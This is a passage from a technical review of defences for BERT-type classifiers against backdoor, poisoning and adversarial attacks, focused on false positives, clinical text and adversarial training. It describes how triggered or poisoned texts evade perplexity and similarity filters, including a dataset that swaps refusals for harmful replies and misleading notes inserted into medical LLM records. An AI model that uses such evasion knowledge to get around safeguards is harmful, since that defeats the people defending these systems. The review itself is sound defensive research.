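Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter wrongly rejected 5% of clean validation texts. They also adapted ONION to reject whole texts, with the same 5% error rate on clean texts. The table gives the average results, in per cent, for BERT over six backdoor attacks.

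| Dataset | DAN: clean rejected | DAN: attacks missed | ONION: clean rejected | ONION: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 39.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 25.1 |
| Tweets | 6.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 67.7 |

DAN detected 90% to 99% of triggered texts on average, far more than ONION, with a similar effect on clean texts. It did worst on tweets, missing 30% of triggered texts in one attack. In another attack on tweets, it rejected 7.7% of clean texts, about 1.5 times the allowed rate.

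These rejection rates cover only clean texts that get the label an attacker would want, such as "positive" or "non-offensive". If half of all clean texts get that label, a rate of 6% means the filter rejects 3% of all clean texts. But in a spam classifier that label is "not spam", so the rejected clean texts are mostly valid messages that would otherwise have been delivered. Because attacks are usually rare, even a 5% rate can make most alarms false, as the base-rate calculation showed.

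DAN is also fast, because it uses vectors that BERT calculates anyway. ONION runs GPT-2 once for the full text and once more for each word, or 209 times for a 208-word review.

### Opposites and unfamiliar subjects

Both FGWS and DAN use closeness between vectors as a sign that something is normal or equivalent. This can fail on benign text in two ways.

FGWS takes some of its replacement words from GloVe, a set of word vectors calculated from which words occur near one another in large collections of text. Opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive", or "funny" and "unfunny", often occur in the same surroundings, so their vectors can be close even though the words would lead to different labels.

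FGWS prefers the most frequent candidate, which raises the risk of swapping a word for its opposite. If "funny" is among the neighbours of the rarer "unfunny", the filter may turn a benign negative review into a positive one. The classifier's confidence in "negative" then drops sharply, and the filter rejects the review because of its own substitution. Some synonym-based defences avoid this by using vectors adjusted to push opposites apart. Mozes and colleagues did not count the false positives caused by such swaps, so their share of the total is unknown.

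The second problem is that DAN compares whole texts with the clean examples, and a valid message on a new subject may not resemble them. Researchers use similar distance measures to detect text from an unfamiliar source, so a distance filter would probably react to a new subject as well as to an attack. FGWS has a related weakness because it counts word frequencies in the classifier's training data. If that data consists of film reviews, a common accounting term may look rare.

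A modest shift in scores can cause many false positives. Suppose the scores of clean texts follow a bell curve and the threshold gives a false-positive rate of 5%. If messages on a new subject score one standard deviation higher on average, the rate rises to about 26%. A stricter threshold that gives 1% on familiar text would give about 9% on the new subject. As with FGWS, the reference and test texts for DAN came from the same dataset, so DAN's rate of 5% to 6% is weak evidence of its rate on messages from elsewhere.

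### False positives in a new domain

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, measured false positives on several subjects, but for trained classifiers instead of similarity filters. They studied attacks on search engines that insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, or add search terms to an unrelated passage, so that the altered passage ranks high. Their two filters use ModernBERT, a 2024 successor of BERT, to tell altered passages from clean ones.

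Both filters were trained on passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of web text used in search research. They differed only in the sentences inserted into the training passages. One filter's sentences came from MS MARCO itself, and the other's came from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements generated by a language model. The table gives the percentage of clean passages that each filter flagged.

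| Passages | Trained with ordinary sentences | Trained with hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Web search (two test sets, same source as training) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Climate claims (Climate-FEVER) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Finance (FiQA) | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Nutrition and health (NFCorpus) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Covid-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Most false-positive rates stayed below 2%, including those for scientific and health-related text, so a new subject does not always raise the rate. The exception was FiQA, a collection of questions and answers about finance, where the filter trained with hateful sentences wrongly flagged about 12.6% of clean passages, compared with about 0.7% on web text.

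Tamber and Lin suggest that the writing style caused the errors. Internet users wrote the FiQA passages informally and often used coarse language, which the filters may have mistaken for inserted abuse. Tamber and Lin did not test this explanation, but the filter trained to recognise hateful sentences made four times as many errors as the other, which supports it. The other filter also did worse on FiQA than elsewhere, so informal writing may cause errors even when the training examples contain no abuse.

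A filter can flag few clean passages on a new subject and still miss more attacks there. On Covid-19 research, the filter trained with ordinary sentences flagged 1.4% of clean passages. It missed 8.9% of passages with an ordinary sentence inserted, compared with less than 1% on web text. An organisation that tests a filter only on its own benign messages would not notice this loss of protection.

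### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to remove poisoned texts before training, so that the classifier never learns the backdoor. A false positive then removes a useful training example instead of rejecting a user's message.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters that developers use to clean web text and program code for training language models. Some of these filters apply simple rules about length, symbols and repetition, and one measures perplexity with DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2. They also rebuilt four complete public cleaning procedures. They measured which texts passed the filters but trained no classifier on the filtered data, so the results don't show how filtering would affect a model's behaviour.

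They ran three published sets of poisoned texts through the filters, along with the clean original of each text. One set was 445 film-review sentences with rare-word triggers of the kind that ONION targets. In all three sets, the shares of poisoned and clean texts that passed the filters differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. For the film reviews, the individual filters applied in sequence kept 3.4 percentage points fewer poisoned texts than clean ones, a difference of about 15 of the 445. The perplexity filter accounted for the whole difference, and the public procedures, which leave it out, kept equal shares of both.

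The perplexity formula helps explain why this filter did so little, even though ONION uses perplexity to find the same triggers. ONION compares a text with the same text minus one word, whereas a filter for whole texts compares different texts, whose natural perplexities vary so much that one strange word may not stand out. A threshold low enough to catch that word would also remove many clean texts with an unusual style.

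Some poisoned texts were more likely to pass the filter than the originals. In a dataset designed to make chatbots give harmful answers, the attackers had replaced short refusals with longer, fluent replies, which score higher on a filter based on length and form.

The same rules can remove nearly all clean text of one kind. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 pieces of real technical documentation from seven software projects. The filtering procedure used to build FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, kept 0.3% of them, while the procedure for C4, another collection, kept 55.3%. Most of FineWeb's removals came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which documentation full of numbers and symbols often breaks. FineWeb's procedure kept 1.6% of similar-looking documentation that a service had generated with deliberate errors to sabotage AI training, so it removed the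 genuine documents slightly more often than the flawed ones.

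## When filters discard legitimate medical wording

Medical text has most of the features that make benign text look altered. It is full of rare words, abbreviations and clipped sentences, and is often typed in a hurry. A defence tuned on film reviews or news can flag this ordinary wording as an attack, and may remove or replace the diagnosis.

### Why clinical text looks suspicious

BERT's vocabulary comes from general text and lacks many medical terms. In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) built a medical vocabulary from hospital notes and medical article abstracts and compared it with BERT's. BERT's vocabulary splits "paracetamol" into "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol", while the medical one keeps it whole. "Choledocholithiasis" (stones in the bile duct) becomes seven fragments with BERT's vocabulary and two with the medical one. In a million-word sample of medical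 text, about 13% of the words were whole in the medical vocabulary but split in BERT's.

BERT can still learn what such combinations mean. El Boukkouri and colleagues trained a BERT model further on about a billion words of medical text without changing its vocabulary. Its accuracy on MedNLI, a test of whether one clinical sentence follows from another, rose from 77.7% to 84.3%. But a defence that looks for odd spellings may still treat "paracetamol" as a typo, just as it would "natuee".

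In *CLIP*, Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2021) counted the words that BERT splits in 100 sentences from each of three sources. The average per sentence was 2.10 in hospital discharge notes, 2.15 in summaries of events from Wikipedia and 0.91 in CNN news. A filter that performs badly on clinical notes may therefore also do so on other text full of names and specialist terms.

Medical abbreviations also cause problems. BERT splits "pt", short for "patient", into "p" and "t". The sentence "He denies any SOB", an example from *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021), uses "SOB" to mean shortness of breath. In everyday English "SOB" is an insult, so a filter built on general text could flag it as offensive rather than as a misspelling. An abbreviation can also have several medical meanings, as *Automated SNOMED CT concept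 and attribute relationship detection* notes.

Clipped grammar raises perplexity. A doctor can read "Pt c/o SOB x3d, no CP" as a patient complaining of three days of breathlessness without chest pain. A language model trained on web pages would probably give most of these words a low probability, so the whole note would look unusual even if it mentioned no rare drugs.

The number of natural typos in clinical text depends on its source. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition*, cite studies that put errors at about 5% to 17% of hastily written medical text. But *KneeTex*, which describes a system for extracting information from knee MRI reports, gives an average of only 0.83 typing errors per report. A filter threshold that suits one department's text may therefore be far too strict for another's.

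### Following "dysphagia" through three defences

"Dysphagia" means trouble swallowing, and "dysphasia" means impaired language. The words differ by one letter, and a stroke can cause both conditions. In an invented example, a hospital uses BERT to sort referrals and receives the message "Pt has dysphagia since stroke", which belongs under "swallowing".

Without a defence, WordPiece might split "dysphagia" into "dys", "pha" and "gia", and "dysphasia" into "dys", "pha" and "sia", so that only the last piece differs.

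A spellchecker whose dictionary contains "dysphasia" but not "dysphagia" treats "dysphagia" as a typo, because the words are one edit apart, and replaces it with "dysphasia". The surrounding words do not help much, since both conditions fit a sentence about a stroke. A corrector that replaces unknown words with a neutral one would turn "dysphagia" into "a". Robust encodings might give the two words the same code, because deleting one letter can turn either of them into "dysphaia".

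A rarity filter such as ONION deletes words that greatly raise a text's perplexity. In the earlier calculation, a rare name added about 26 to the perplexity of an ordinary 40-word message. In a five-word clinical note with a starting perplexity of 400, an equally rare word adds about 2,100, so the filter is far more likely to delete it.

A similarity filter such as FGWS could replace "dysphagia" with "dysphasia" if the second word is more common in the training data, since both words appear in texts about strokes and may have similar vectors. BERT's probability for the label "swallowing" might then fall from 95% to 10%, and the filter would reject the message as an attack. If a hospital instead used the filter to rewrite messages, BERT would label the message based on the wrong condition.

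| Defence | What BERT receives for the final label |
|---|---|
| None | pt has dysphagia since stroke |
| Spellchecker that knows only "dysphasia" | pt has dysphasia since stroke |
| Corrector with a neutral word | pt has a since stroke |
| Rarity filter | pt has since stroke |
| Similarity filter that rewrites | pt has dysphasia since stroke |
| Similarity filter that rejects | nothing, because the filter rejects the message |

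The versions with "dysphasia" are the hardest to catch because they are fluent and BERT may confidently assign them to "language". A patient who cannot swallow safely could then wait for the wrong assessment, whereas a rejected message at least leaves a record that staff can check. Similar drug names create the same risk, and Lee and colleagues cite research on the prescribing errors that even people make because of them.

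How often this happens is unknown. The tests of ONION, FGWS and DAN described earlier used reviews, news and tweets, and none of the clinical studies discussed here reports how many medical terms a similarity filter discards before the text reaches BERT. The mechanism is inferred from how the filters work and how BERT splits medical words.

### A detector for altered hospital summaries

Wang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, measured false positives on real clinical text for a detector placed in front of a BERT model. They explain that the usual text defences are poorly suited to clinical notes, which already contain many misspellings and abbreviations, so an odd spelling is weak evidence of an attack. Some defences also need synonyms, which are hard to find for the many proper nouns in these notes.

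Their detector, MATCH, compares the text with other data about the same patient. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text, reads the summary written when a patient leaves hospital and predicts whether the patient will return within 30 days. A second network reads measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results from the last 120 hours of the stay. Two further networks convert the results into vectors of the same kind, which training brings close together for unaltered records. MATCH flags a summary when the distance between its two vectors exceeds a threshold:

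$$\lVert p_1(F_1(m_1)) - p_2(F_2(m_2)) \rVert_2 > \delta$$

Here $m_1$ is the summary and $m_2$ the measurements. $F_1$ and $F_2$ extract features from them, $p_1$ and $p_2$ convert the features into comparable vectors, and $\delta$ is the threshold.

Wang and colleagues let an attacker change up to 16% of the words. MATCH caught just over 60% of altered summaries, whether the changes were typos or word substitutions. It also flagged 30% of unaltered summaries in the typo test and 20% in the substitution test. At these rates, if 1% of all summaries were altered, only 2% to 3% of those MATCH flagged would be altered.

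Since there are only two labels, the researchers also used MATCH to change predictions by reversing the label of every flagged summary. Under the word-substitution attack, this raised accuracy from 40.7% to 52.5%. They do not report the effect on unaltered summaries, where ClinicalBERT alone scored 67.2%. If MATCH flagged 20% of these, and right and wrong predictions were equally likely to be flagged, accuracy would fall to about 60%. On those assumptions, reversing labels would reduce total errors only if attackers had altered more than a third of summaries.

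MATCH flags summaries that disagree with the measurements and does not check individual words, so these false positives are not evidence that medical words look like attacks. A summary can differ from the measurements for good reasons. For example, it may mention that the patient lives alone, which affects the chance of readmission but does not appear in a blood test.

A simpler filter in the same study does depend on wording. It flags summaries in which Pyspellchecker marks too many words as misspelled. It could not reliably detect word substitutions, because altered and unaltered summaries had similar numbers of these words. It was more useful against typos, especially when the attacker changed many words. Together with MATCH, it caught nearly all the summaries altered with typos and flagged almost no unaltered ones.

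This result is better than the warning about natural misspellings suggests, but the attack was easy to notice. Mullenbach and colleagues report that discharge notes in the hospital database Wang and colleagues used average more than 1,400 words. Even the mildest attack tested, limited to 4% of words, could alter 56 words in a note of that length. An attacker who needed only two or three typos could hide them among the doctor's own mistakes.

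### Removing the words that name the diagnosis

Some defences remove legitimate words on purpose. *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification* (Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad, 2023) studied a classifier that assigns cancer pathology reports to 25 categories, such as breast, lung and sarcoma. The classifier was not BERT but a convolutional neural network (CNN), which recognises short patterns of words. It relied heavily on the category names. Adding the word "breast" three times to the end of every report reduced the classifier's score from 96.2% to 23.4%.

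The defence filters out category names during training, so the classifier has to learn from other words. Adding "breast", "sarcoma" or "lymphoma" to a report then had almost no effect. On unattacked reports, micro F1 fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. If each report has one category, micro F1 equals accuracy, and the drop amounts to about ten more errors among 1,272 reports. Retraining alone could account for some of these errors.

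The macro F1 score, which gives each category equal weight, fell by twice as much, from 94.0% to 92.4%, so the defence seems to have done more harm in the rarer categories. Fatehi and colleagues state that the filtering does not affect overall accuracy. This is nearly true on average, but less true for patients with uncommon cancers.

The loss was small probably because the classifier had been trained without the names. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the names of only three categories in the test reports and kept the original classifier, which had learned to rely on those names. Its score fell to 92.3%, which meant about 50 more errors. Installing a filter in front of an existing classifier is closer to this second case, since the filter removes words that the classifier has learned to rely on.

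These figures may not fully apply to BERT, which uses more of the context. A pathology report also describes the tissue and the operation in detail, so other words can reveal the type of cancer. But in "Pt has dysphagia since stroke", no other word reveals the diagnosis, and retraining would not help.

### Two recent tests on other medical systems

Two studies from October 2026 measured similar side effects in newer medical systems. Neither tests a BERT classifier.

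*TWINGUARD-LITE* (Chu and Islam, 2026) describes a gateway for a future system that keeps a continuously updated digital model of a patient. Each proposed update, such as a new drug or laboratory result, must pass the gateway before the system stores it. The researchers took the benign updates from real intensive-care records and generated the attacks. They did not run a language model.

The anomaly detector tested for comparison resembles a perplexity filter. It scores each character by how improbable it is given the four before it, and flags an update if its average score is at least two standard deviations above the benign average. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would flag about 2.3% of benign updates. It flagged 4.9%, so legitimate records contained more unusual-looking entries than a bell curve would predict. A typical drug entry reads "2 ML - DIGOXIN 0.25 MG/ML IJ SOLN".

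In an average run, the detector wrongly flagged about 1,386 of 28,041 benign updates and caught 24% of 1,090 attacks. Its precision was 16%, so about five out of six alarms were false. Attacks made up 3.7% of the updates in this test. If they made up 1%, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 5%, and if they made up 0.1%, about 0.5%.

The detector did worst on values copied from another patient's record. It flagged 4% of these attacks, a slightly lower rate than for benign updates. The copied values were genuine clinical text, so nothing in their wording indicated an attack.

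Chu and Islam's own gateway checks where an update comes from, which patient it belongs to and whether it conflicts with a drug already in the record. It caught 90.5% of attacks and rejected only 0.033% of benign updates. This result depends on trustworthy source information. When one kind of attack carried a false source label, the gateway caught only 62.6% of all attacks.

The gateway's few false positives all involved the same two heart drugs, amiodarone and digoxin. A rule treats them as conflicting, although doctors can deliberately prescribe them together with a reduced dose of digoxin. The gateway rejected 32.8% of benign updates that named either drug, about 1,000 times the overall rate. The cases came from only eight patients, so the percentage is imprecise. A filter in front of BERT could likewise have a very low average false-positive rate but a high one for a particular drug.

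The other study, *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), covers groups of large language models that discuss a medical case and choose an answer. The attacker inserts a misleading note into the patient's record. The defence separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement may have influenced the answer, another model checks all the judgements against the findings. The defence removes those the model flags as unsupported, and the group answers again.

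To measure the harm to legitimate text, Sakib and colleagues also inserted true notes that pointed to the correct answer. The results for the hardest set of questions, MedMisXpertQA, were as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No note | 37% |
| True note, no defence | 83% |
| True note, full defence | 52% |
| True note, all judgements removed from flagged records | 40% |

The full defence removed about two-thirds of the benefit of the true note. Removing every judgement from flagged records without checking each one eliminated nearly all of it. On an easier set of questions, the true note raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, and the full defence reduced it to 93%.

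The model that checks the judgements keeps only notes it can confirm, so the defence tends to remove information the model does not already know. Among the removed true notes that led to a wrong answer, 92% belonged to questions the system also got wrong without the note. A filter that treats unfamiliar words as suspicious has a similar bias.

The defence changed only 0.2% of correct answers on records without an inserted note, so an evaluation limited to those records would have made it look almost harmless. The true notes are a deliberately severe test because each one points to the answer, but important information in a real record can also be concentrated in one sentence.

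### When correcting medical text helps

Leaving clinical text as it is also causes errors. Moradi and colleagues made at most one small change to each text and measured ClinicalBERT's performance on four tasks. The table's first two columns give F1 scores, the third gives accuracy, and the fourth gives the correlation with human similarity ratings, all multiplied by 100.

| Change to the text | Finding medical terms | Classifying relations | Does one sentence follow from another? | Sentence similarity |
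|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 73.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| One letter deleted | 67.9 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 74.9 |
| A common misspelling | 66.9 | 65.8 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| A phrase abbreviated | 67.1 | 67.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| An abbreviation written out | 69.3 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |

A single misspelling lowered the scores by 7 to 11 points, so a good corrector could be valuable. But writing out abbreviations, which a developer might consider harmless cleaning, also lowered them by about 4 to 6 points. The unaltered scores are for the whole test set, while the last two rows probably cover only texts that contained a suitable phrase or abbreviation, so part of the difference may come from those texts being harder. An ambiguous abbreviation can also be written out wrongly.

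Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for spelling correction. They used BERT to find entities such as organs, operations and diagnoses in surgical pathology records of lung cancer patients. They inserted artificial typos into about 7% of the words. Correcting these typos raised the F1 score for finding entities from 0.60 to 0.85.

Their corrector finds similarly spelled words in a dictionary of about 2.4 million entries, taken from abstracts of medical research. It scores each candidate by combining its frequency with the probability that BERT's masked language model gives it in the sentence:

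$$\text{score} = \lambda \cdot \text{frequency score} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{context score}$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. In the pathology records, using context raised the corrector's precision from 0.59 to 0.70 and its recall from 0.70 to 0.76.

Most of the benefit came from entities that BERT had missed because of typos. BERT found the first word of 31% of organ names before correction and 82% afterwards. For tumour sizes, it found 99% both times, probably because the typos were changed letters and sizes are mostly numbers.

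Correction helped much less on research abstracts that mention diseases. With 16% of words misspelled, it raised the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.79, far below the 0.89 that BERT achieved without typos. Lee and colleagues suggest that disease names in these abstracts are longer, and that typos affect long names less. This could explain why typos lowered the score less, but not why the corrector failed to recover most of the loss.

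Another possible reason is that the corrector also changed words that were already right. The paper does not test it on unaltered text, but its figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that precision means the share of changed words that the corrector changed correctly. The pathology records contained 3,617 typos among 49,668 words. A recall of 0.76 means that the corrector repaired about 2,750 of them, and a precision of 0.70 means that it also made about 1,180 wrong changes. Only about 870 typos were left unrepaired, so at least 310 of the wrong changes must have been to words that were already correct.

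By this estimate, the corrector damaged 0.7% to 2.6% of correct words in the pathology records and about 5% to 8% in the research abstracts. The higher rate may be why correction helped so little in the abstracts.

Whether such a corrector does more good than harm depends on how many typos the text contains. The next table applies the rates for the pathology records to 1,000 words with different shares of typos.

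| Words misspelled | Typos repaired | Correct words damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3%, as in the test | 55 | 6 to 24 |
| 2% | 15 | 7 to 25 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 7 to 25 |

The corrector repairs more words than it damages only if more than about 1% to 3% of words are misspelled. If the knee MRI reports averaged 200 words, about 0.4% of their words would contain a typo, and running the corrector would probably do more harm than good. This comparison treats all words as equally important, so the break-even point is higher if the damaged words are mostly rare diagnoses and drug names.

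A medical dictionary reduces the damage because the corrector can leave listed terms unchanged. Lee and colleagues removed words from their dictionary that appeared fewer than 20 times in the research abstracts, so a new drug or a local abbreviation could still be missing. A larger dictionary also hides some errors. If a doctor types "dysphasia" instead of "dysphagia", a check that flags only unlisted words will miss the error because both words are listed.

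False corrections deserve more weight than missed typos when an organisation chooses a corrector for existing records. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Spanish clinical text that evaluated correctors for this reason with F0.5, a version of the F1 score that gives precision more weight than recall.

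Correction can work well when the text has a narrow purpose and a reliable list of valid terms. Sun and colleagues also describe MEDIC, a system tested at Amazon Pharmacy that standardises prescription instructions and checks the result against a catalogue of medicines. MEDIC reduced near-misses, errors that staff caught before they reached a patient, by 33%. Standardising the wording was only one part of the system, so its share of the improvement is unknown. No comparable catalogue covers everything a doctor might validly write in a general hospital note.

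El Boukkouri and colleagues' CharacterBERT avoids the need to choose a correction by building one vector for each word from its characters, instead of splitting the word with WordPiece. They trained it and an ordinary BERT model on the same medical text, then misspelled 40% of the words in the MedNLI test set. CharacterBERT scored about five points higher than BERT on the misspelled text and less than one point higher on clean text. Its initial training took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT, but the finished model was slightly faster on most of the tasks. The researchers tested it only on random typos, not on deliberate attacks.

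## Choosing a defence and limiting its cost

A developer who does not want to edit or reject users' messages can instead change how they train the classifier. In published tests, this has usually had little effect on average clean accuracy and has sometimes raised it.

### Training on harder examples

In ordinary fine-tuning, the program adjusts BERT's weights to lower the loss on each training text. Adversarial training first makes the text harder. The simplest version adds attacked texts to the training data. Another version leaves the words alone and adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to their vectors $X$, choosing the disturbance that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the disturbed vectors:

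$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. A method called PGD searches for the disturbance in several steps, each moving the vectors a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest. FreeLB and TAVAT are variants of PGD.

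Temperature scaling changes the softmax function instead. During training, the program divides the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before it calculates the probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two labels and no temperature scaling, a gap of 3.0 between the scores gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 95%. At a temperature of 10, the same gap gives 57%, and reaching 95% takes a gap of about 29.

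Wang and Lin tested two versions. TTSO uses a temperature of 10 for every text, and their own TTSO++ raises it slightly when the classifier is uncertain. They also tested label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards slightly less than 100% confidence, and Flooding-X, which stops the loss from falling below a set level. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on the SST-2 film-review sentences. The last column compares training times with ordinary fine-tuning, but Wang and Lin measured these on RoBERTa.

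| Defence | Clean | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 6.59 | 28.08 | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64 | 8.73 | 34.27 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98 | 8.57 | 31.80 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.64 | 10.71 | 34.32 | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.84 | 11.64 | 30.37 | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 39.21 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 | 15.54 | 39.37 | 1.2 |
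| TTSO | 91.71 | 41.63 | 50.85 | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76 | 43.27 | 53.27 | 1.1 |

PGD raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points, or 20 of the 1,821 test sentences, and Flooding-X lowered it by 1.7 points, or 31 sentences. The changes on the benchmark's three other BERT tasks were also within this range. The paper reports one score per defence and no range between training runs, so some of these differences may come from the random seed. It also doesn't report the number of flipped predictions.

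These methods don't slow the finished classifier, but they can make training take much longer. On a smaller paraphrase dataset, PGD took 10.2 times as long as ordinary training.

Temperature scaling gives by far the most protection in the table, but some of it may not be real. If the finished classifier no longer divides its scores by 10, a gap of 29 between two scores gives a probability of almost 100%. TextFooler then has little information to guide its search, as when MaskPure reported only the winning label. Wang and Lin call this effect in overconfident models an "illusion of robustness" and argue that temperature scaling counteracts it. However, they ran both attacks with default settings, and an attacker who rescales the probabilities might do more damage.

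The advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO is also uncertain. Its formula is:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels it cannot exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change may not explain a gain of 1.6 points under TextFooler. A developer trying TTSO++ should follow the formula rather than the passage in the paper that describes the opposite rule, a lower temperature for uncertain texts.

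### The 2021 benchmark on news and full reviews

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences on BERT using longer texts. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler.

| Defence | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 19.1 | 92.1 / 10.3 |
| Adding attacked texts to the training data | 94.4 / 38.6 | 91.9 / 19.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 / 24.8 | 93.2 / 26.0 |
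| FreeLB | 94.7 / 31.6 | 93.0 / 29.4 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 / 31.0 | 93.0 / 28.2 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 51.5 | 93.2 / 45.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 / 28.7 | 90.4 / 28.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 / 28.2 | 87.8 / 19.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 31.8 | 91.5 / 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 / 37.9 | 92.3 / 22.0 |

As in Wang and Lin's test, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT slightly raised clean accuracy. DNE and ASCC, which change each word's vector only within the region spanned by its synonyms, lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 4.3 points. Poor entries in the synonym table could explain the drop, since they would teach the classifier to treat words with different meanings alike.

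The protection figures are not comparable between the two benchmarks, because Li and colleagues set stricter limits on the attacker.

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, removes the fixed limit on the disturbance and searches for more steps. On news, clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps and accuracy under attack was highest with 30, so the developer has to choose which to favour. Even with 30 steps, clean accuracy was above that of undefended BERT. Wang and Lin did not include FreeLB++, so neither benchmark shows whether it protects better than temperature scaling.

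Adding attacked texts to the training data barely affected clean accuracy here, but Gupta and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 4.0 points. A single bad synonym is more likely to change the meaning of a short sentence than of a full review, which may explain part of the difference. To use this method, the developer also has to know which attack to expect.

### Why medical results conflict

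In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) report better results on clean text after adversarial training. They attacked four BERT-type models already trained on medical or scientific text, using five tasks that included sentence classification and judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another. They then retrained the models on a mixture of original and attacked texts. Scores on clean text rose by 2.4 points on average, and scores on attacked text by 11.3.

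Word substitutions raised scores on clean text by about 2.7 points on average, typos by about 1.3, and both together by about 3.3. On the largest test set, which has 5,000 sentences from research abstracts, using both raised the score by 2.3 points on average. That gain is about 115 sentences, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, found a small loss. They trained BioBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, to sort 3,140 patient notes into 18 specialties. They then added extra training texts made in different ways, keeping the number of added texts the same:

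| Added training texts | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0 |
| Successful TextFooler attacks | 72.1 |
| Random synonyms from WordNet | 80.3 |
| Words with similar vectors | 80.9 |
| Words chosen by a masked language model | 84.9 |
| Unfinished attacks | 85.6 |

The unfinished attacks are texts that lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label without changing its prediction. Zhang and colleagues argue that successful attacks distort the classifier because they lie on the wrong side of the boundary between labels, while unfinished ones cover the space around the original text without crossing that boundary.

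The 0.9-point loss is weak evidence that adversarial training harms accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested on 628 notes, a fifth of the total, so the loss amounts to about six notes. The gains from other kinds of added text are much larger, at 7 to 13 points, or roughly 46 to 79 notes.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Moradi and Samwald compared adversarial training only with no added text, so their gain could come from having more training data, as they suggest. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with adding ordinary variations of the text, which worked much better. The studies also used different attacks. Moradi and Samwald combined four attack programs and adapted the word substitutions to medicine, using word vectors calculated from medical articles. Zhang and colleagues used only TextFooler and describe no such adaptation, so more of its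 substitutes may have been wrong for medical text.

Even adapted substitutions can change the meaning of a text. In one of Moradi and Samwald's examples, the attack changes "acute STEMI", a type of heart attack, to "severe STEMI" and keeps the original label. "Acute" means sudden, not severe. Training on many such pairs could teach a classifier to ignore the difference, and average accuracy might not reveal the problem.

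Disturbing the word vectors during training avoids bad synonyms and adds no new sentences. In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) tried four such methods on PubMedBERT, a BERT model trained on medical abstracts. F1 rose by an average of about 0.6 points across six datasets for finding medical terms or the relations between them. The largest gain is uncertain because two tables in the paper give different scores for that dataset. Disturbing a random half of the training batches worked about as well and nearly halved the training computation for the multi-step methods. The results show no harm to benign text, but they don't measure protection because Chen and colleagues did not attack the models.

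For a hospital, the choice of starting model may matter more than any of these methods. In Zhang and colleagues' test, BERT scored 69.4% and BioBERT 73.0% with ordinary training.

### Acting only on suspected texts

If an organisation still needs a defence that changes or rejects text, it can limit the damage by applying the defence to fewer texts. ADFAR, for example, uses a detector to choose which texts to randomise. Its developers found that it protects the classifier without sacrificing accuracy, according to Gupta and colleagues, whose own results in the earlier table do not support this. ADFAR lost 1.8 to 5.4 points of clean accuracy, and on MNLI, where the loss was largest, it did hardly better than SAFER, which randomises every text.

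False alarms alone probably don't explain such a loss. If a detector flags a share $q$ of benign texts and randomising them lowers accuracy by $d$ points within that group, the overall loss is $q \times d$. If the detector flags 5% of benign texts and accuracy on them drops 10 points, overall accuracy falls by half a point. At the same 10-point drop, the detector would have to flag 54% of benign texts to cause a 5.4-point loss. ADFAR also retrains the classifier, which may have caused part of the loss. A tester can check this by running the retrained classifier with the random swaps turned off.

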